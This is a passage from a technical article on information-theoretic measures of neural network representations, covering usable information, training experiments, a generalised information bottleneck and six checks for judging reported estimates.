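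In the one-unit example, suppose the analyst adds noise only to w. The output is vwX, so an error in w changes the output in proportion to v. If w is multiplied by 10 and v is divided by 10, an error in w can be ten times as large for the same effect on the output, and the effective information stays the same. The full method adds noise to all the weights at once. Raising w while lowering v to match doesn't change the output, so F has no inverse and the analyst has to limit the noise in that direction some other way.

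The analyst also has to choose β, the overall amount of noise. Achille and colleagues treat their encoding of the weights as arbitrary and compare it to choosing a unit of measurement. Their measure comes closest of the three candidates to capturing what a network uses, but its value depends on β.

### Making the observer explicit

Mutual information counts everything that an observer with unlimited computing power could work out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the observer to a set V of prediction rules, such as all linear classifiers. Each rule f takes an activation pattern t and assigns a probability f[t](y) to every label y. The remaining uncertainty about the label is the lowest average loss that any rule in V can achieve:

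H_V(Y|T) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[t](y).

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the observer doesn't see T. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T).

The set V must allow the observer to ignore T, so the usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, the usable information equals the ordinary I(T;Y).

For example, let T consist of two fair random bits, a and b, and let the label Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. I(T;Y) is 1 bit, but a linear classifier (logistic regression) does no better than guessing, so the usable information is zero. Suppose the next layer computes max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a). Their sum is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, so a linear classifier can now predict the label as accurately as we like. The usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while I(T;Y) stays at 1 bit.

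Xu and colleagues describe this as creating information through computation, in violation of the data processing inequality. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which defines another measure for observers with limited computing power, also states that computation can create information. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead says that processing only makes existing information more usable. These descriptions differ mostly in wording, since the inequality concerns ordinary mutual information, which does not increase.

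Usable information suits the study of layers because each layer can make the label easier to predict. It also avoids the rescaling problem if the observer is linear and can use weights of any size, because such an observer can undo any rescaling of the units. This observer can also undo the mixing in the layer that outputs (a, a + 0.1b).

Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that the sampling error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, if the set of rules is simple enough and the log-probabilities are bounded. For an observer that makes linear predictions with weights of limited size, their bound on the error is 0.31 nats for 10,000 samples and 0.03 nats for a million, with 90% confidence, if inputs and outputs have length at most 1. The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions. The guarantee for 10,000 samples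 is weak, because the usable information in this case cannot exceed 0.5 nats. Limiting the size of the weights also makes usable information depend on scale again.

The main drawback is that the analyst now has to choose V. The observer misses real dependences if V is too simple and overfits the sample if V is too complex. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) aptly calls the measure "observer-relative". The measure is also asymmetric, since predicting Y from T may be easy when predicting T from Y is hard. Because later layers can have more usable information than earlier ones, an analyst can no longer use the data processing inequality to spot bad estimates.

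#### Usable information during training

In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) used small neural networks as the observers. They measured usable information as the entropy of a label minus the observer's loss on test data. The same calculation gives a lower bound on I(T;Y).

In one experiment, ResNet-18, an image classifier, was trained to identify only whether a CIFAR-10 image's class number was odd or even. The usable information about this answer in the last layer rose towards 1 bit. Information about which of the ten classes the image belonged to also rose at first, although the network was not trained on those labels, and then fell at around epoch 100.

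In a simpler task, a ReLU network received the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard and the colours of two targets, one on the left and one on the right. It had to choose the target that matched the checkerboard's main colour. After training, the last layer held about 1 bit of usable information about the direction (left or right) and almost none about the colour, even though the network needed the colour to choose the direction. Kleinman and colleagues also trained some networks to report the colour before training them on the direction task. These networks generalised worse on the second task, and those with two possible colours kept some of the colour information.

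This is good evidence that ReLU networks can discard a specific irrelevant variable, which is a narrower claim than saying that I(X;T) falls. A fall in usable information could also mean the variable has only become harder to extract. But in the smallest network, plots of the last layer's three units showed overlapping activations for red and green, which suggests much of the colour information was gone.

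### A generalised information bottleneck

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, keep mutual information but change the variables. In place of I(X;T), they use

(1/2n) Σᵢ [ I(Xᵢ;Q) + I(X₋ᵢ;Q) ].

Here n is the number of input features, Xᵢ is one feature and X₋ᵢ is all the others. Q combines the network's output with the correct label and gives more weight to pairs that occur together more often than expected by chance. The sum is small if the answer depends on all the features together, a dependence called synergy.

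When the task is to tell whether two random bits differ, neither bit alone reveals anything about the answer. If the network is always right and Q equals the label, the new quantity is 0. If the task is instead to report the first bit, the quantity is 0.5 bits. Yet a layer that holds only the answer has an I(X;T) of 1 bit in both cases.

Westphal and colleagues estimated the new quantity with bins and found that it fell during training with all five activation functions they tested, including ReLU, and in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. But when they repeated the ResNet measurements with kernel density estimation and with a method based on Gaussian correlations, neither the old nor the new quantity showed an interpretable pattern.

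Another problem with the binned ResNet result is that its plug-in estimate of I(X₋ᵢ;Q) may not depend on how the network used its input. The experiment used 5,000 images and 30 bins, and reduced each image from 3,072 values to 50 numbers to avoid 6,145 separate estimates. If it binned the 49 numbers in X₋ᵢ jointly, almost every image would have had its own pattern, and the estimate would equal the entropy of Q.

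The new quantity may still help to predict generalisation. A related measure of synergy correlated at −0.79 with the generalisation gap in ResNets of 20 to 110 layers. But the new quantity does not involve a hidden layer, so a fall in it cannot show that layers lose information about their input.

### Checks to ask for

Six checks can help a reader judge how much of a reported value, or of a change during training, comes from the network.

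1. **A sweep of resolutions.** This rules out a pattern that appears at only one bin width or noise level. Lorenzen and colleagues measured the same kind of tanh network with 30, 100 and 256 bins. The values rose with the number of bins, but both phases remained visible in the layers whose curves they could tell apart. With 30 bins, their ReLU network appeared to gain label information from one layer to the next, which is impossible for the true values.

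2. **An untrained network.** Measuring the same design with random weights rules out the architecture and the dataset as the source of the value. A trained network that reaches log₂ N, for example, has not necessarily learned anything, because random weights often give the same value.

3. **Shuffled labels.** Shuffling the labels only for the measurement exposes sampling error in I(T;Y). Training a second network on shuffled labels answers a different question. If that network compresses just as much while it memorises, compression is not a sign that a network has learned a rule that works on new inputs.

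4. **Smaller samples.** If halving the sample lowers the estimate of I(X;T) by about 1 bit, the estimate is probably at its ceiling of log₂ N. If halving it raises the estimate of I(T;Y), the estimate probably includes false information. A stable value makes both problems unlikely.

5. **Rescaled weights.** In a ReLU network, the analyst can multiply the weights and biases of one layer by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10, which leaves every output the same. If the measured information also stays the same, a change in the overall scale of that layer cannot explain the change seen in training.

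6. **Synthetic data with known information.** This rules out an estimator that fails even on simple data with the same number of samples and dimensions. Adilova and colleagues tested estimators on normally distributed inputs with Gaussian dropout. Binning gave values that were too low with wide bins and too high with narrow ones, and in high dimensions it soon reached log₂ N. The analyst should repeat the test after distorting the data invertibly, as Czyż and colleagues did.
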